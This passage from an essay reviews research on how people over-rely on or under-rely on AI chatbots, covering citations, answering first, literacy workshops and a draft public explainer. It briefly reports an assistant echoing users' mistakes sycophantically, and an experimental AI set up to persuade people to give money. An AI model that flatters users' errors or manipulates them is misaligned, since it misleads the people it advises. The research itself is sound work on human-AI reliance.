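Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links without an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers and seemed to increase it for right ones. Links alone worked best in the experiment, but the last column suggests that a more accurate chatbot should give both links and explanations, because people are more likely to accept right answers when they come with an explanation. That calculation assumes all mistakes are equally bad, which is rarely true.

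Links make answers easier to check, but people opened one in only 22% to 28% of cases. Some people found an answer more credible just because it had links. In the medical experiment, one participant assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. The links in the 2025 experiment led to real, relevant and generally accurate pages, but people might find a chatbot that cites badly just as credible.

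Reading the source doesn't remove this danger. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then with an AI system that cited medical literature. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. No group saw the system's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show how much the citations contributed.

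The physicians also judged whether each citation supported the system's answer. When they had been wrong and the system was right, they switched to its answer in 77% of cases if they thought at least one citation supported it, and in 34% if they thought none did. But when they had been right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer in only eight of 23 cases if they thought at least one citation supported the system's answer, and in 23 of 25 if they thought none did.

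These associations may not be causal, because a physician who already leaned towards the system's answer may have read its citations generously. Trusting a supportive citation was usually reasonable, since the system was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support and 66% of the others. Wrong answers with convincing citations are dangerous because readers have little reason to check them further.

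### Answering before the chatbot does

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Bo and Chanda's participants all did this, so neither experiment can show whether it helps. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research in which making people answer first, or withholding information from them, reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did. But three interventions of this general kind failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. They did especially little for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help.

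The evidence doesn't establish what answering first does to underreliance. Someone who has committed to an answer might defend it against good advice.

Users also often tell a chatbot what they think, and their mistakes can make its advice worse. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items for a survival task alone and then worked on the ranking with an AI assistant. Users' errors appeared in the assistant's replies, which made both its advice and the final rankings worse. Training people to write better prompts reduced the direct copying of their mistakes but did not stop errors from spreading. A sensible precaution is to write down a first answer and not share it until the chatbot has given its own, although the study did not test this separately.

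### What do AI literacy courses teach?

Many public explainers focus on how language models work. *Building intuition about large language models* (Christensen, 2026) has seven interactive lessons, which began in a programme for teaching staff at the University of New Mexico. All seven cover what happens inside the models. A second series on using them is planned, but a lesson on catching their mistakes is only tentative.

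*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour after a broader lesson. In a French school, 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models generate text and why they make mistakes. They also practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, they and 40 other pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half the prompts left out important information.

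| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. This is promising because the pupils became more critical mainly where they had reason to be. However, the school assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes were almost unrelated to their scores (correlations of 0.01 and 0.04). Asking people how well they understand AI may therefore be a poor way to judge whether a course worked.

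Clerc and colleagues did not test whether pupils checked facts against outside sources. They cite a 2025 paper by Puppart and Aru, which reports that a short literacy lesson did not reduce overreliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a lesson on how language models work in a randomised experiment with 274 adults. One group acted as a language model in training by picking likely next tokens, imitating example answers and choosing the better of two replies. The other group watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to an AI that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no stated cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

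The odds that the AI persuaded someone were 42% lower after the role-play than after the video (p = .045). If half of the video group had been persuaded, that would correspond to about 37% of the role-play group. The true effect could be anywhere from very small to large, and the role-play included examples of manipulation, so the lesson on training may not explain the whole effect. Resisting persuasion is also different from catching errors, because although it is sensible to refuse a request for money with no stated cause, someone who refuses to donate to a charity hasn't avoided a mistake.

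A lesson can also change what people think an AI values. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), participants relied less on an AI when they were told about values it might have. Whether that was an improvement depends on how good the AI's suggestions were.

### Can literacy teaching spread confusion?

Ishani Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, argue that "AI literacy", as it is now taught, is a product of the confusion it is meant to clear up. They think it is a mistake to dismiss language models as parrots just to counter hype, or to drop the criticism because the models have improved. In their view, the important questions are what people give up when they hand over thinking to a machine, and who is harmed as a result. They want teaching to begin with the people these systems harm most, including workers they displace.

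This is a fair criticism of many syllabuses. Clerc and colleagues acknowledge that their workshop did not cover when to avoid AI altogether. A pupil could learn to write excellent prompts without ever asking whether she would learn more by doing the exercise herself.

Ibrahim and colleagues' case for education addresses part of this critique, though they were not replying to it. They argue that people who know what a system can and can't do are better able to decide when to rely on it. They say courses could correct misconceptions, such as the belief that a chatbot's explanation shows how it reached its answer. Such a lesson can reduce confusion without promoting the product. The researchers concede that education will achieve less if companies design systems that encourage overreliance.

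In their alternative, Ray and Guest describe what happens in a language model as "statistical pattern-matching" that takes the place of thinking. A course that taught this as settled would leave students unprepared for models that prove new theorems. A course could teach the question of who bears the burdens without making this claim, because the question matters whichever account is right.

### How it works or where it fails?

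Researchers do not seem to have directly compared teaching people how chatbots work with teaching them where chatbots fail. Indirect evidence slightly favours teaching where they fail. Drivers who had learned their cruise control's limits handled its failures better, while Rismani and colleagues' longer explanation of a writing assistant did not help people catch its errors. The speech-translation study also supports this, because its participants hardly ever learned from experience that the system made more mistakes on sport than on science, which a teacher could have told them in one sentence.

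Lists of failures go out of date, though. In 2024, a teacher might have warned people that chatbots can't count letters, but most now can. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that literacy programmes publish simple reports on how a model is likely to behave, since few people know what a score of 85% on a standard test means for their own questions. These reports would need updating with every major release.

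Knowledge of how chatbots work lasts longer, but it only helps people who can apply it to a particular answer. Knowing that a chatbot predicts the next token doesn't help someone decide whether to check a recipe. It is closer to what they need to learn that nobody is likely to have checked a particular date during training. The EU's literacy duty lets companies choose between these kinds of lesson, and the trials so far give them little help in choosing.

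### A draft explanation for the public

The following explanation combines the sound parts of the autocomplete, world-model and filtered-sampling accounts. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it.

A chatbot writes its answer piece by piece, choosing words that its training has made likely. It does not copy the answer from a database, although some chatbots search the web first. It has learned a lot about how things work, so it can often solve problems that are new to it. It also sometimes makes things up, and those parts sound like the rest. Developers can train out mistakes most easily when a computer can check the answer, as in maths and programming. Wrong dates, quotations and sources are more likely to slip through. If a mistake would matter, it helps to check the answer somewhere other than the chatbot. If the chatbot gives a link, it helps to open it and see whether the page supports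 the answer.

The explanation mentions checks during training only alongside what they miss, because people might otherwise assume developers have already removed the errors. The sentence about solving new problems is there to keep people from relying on chatbots too little, but it could make some readers trust them too much. The explanation doesn't cover agents, and people need separate advice about what to let agents access and change.

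A fair test would randomly give people this text, a short list of current failures, both or neither. They would then do tasks using a chatbot that gave some right answers and some fluent wrong ones, and they could also search the web. Researchers would count the wrong answers people accepted, the right ones they rejected and the sources they opened, and repeat the test a month later. If each person saw one wrong answer, the study would need about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who caught it.
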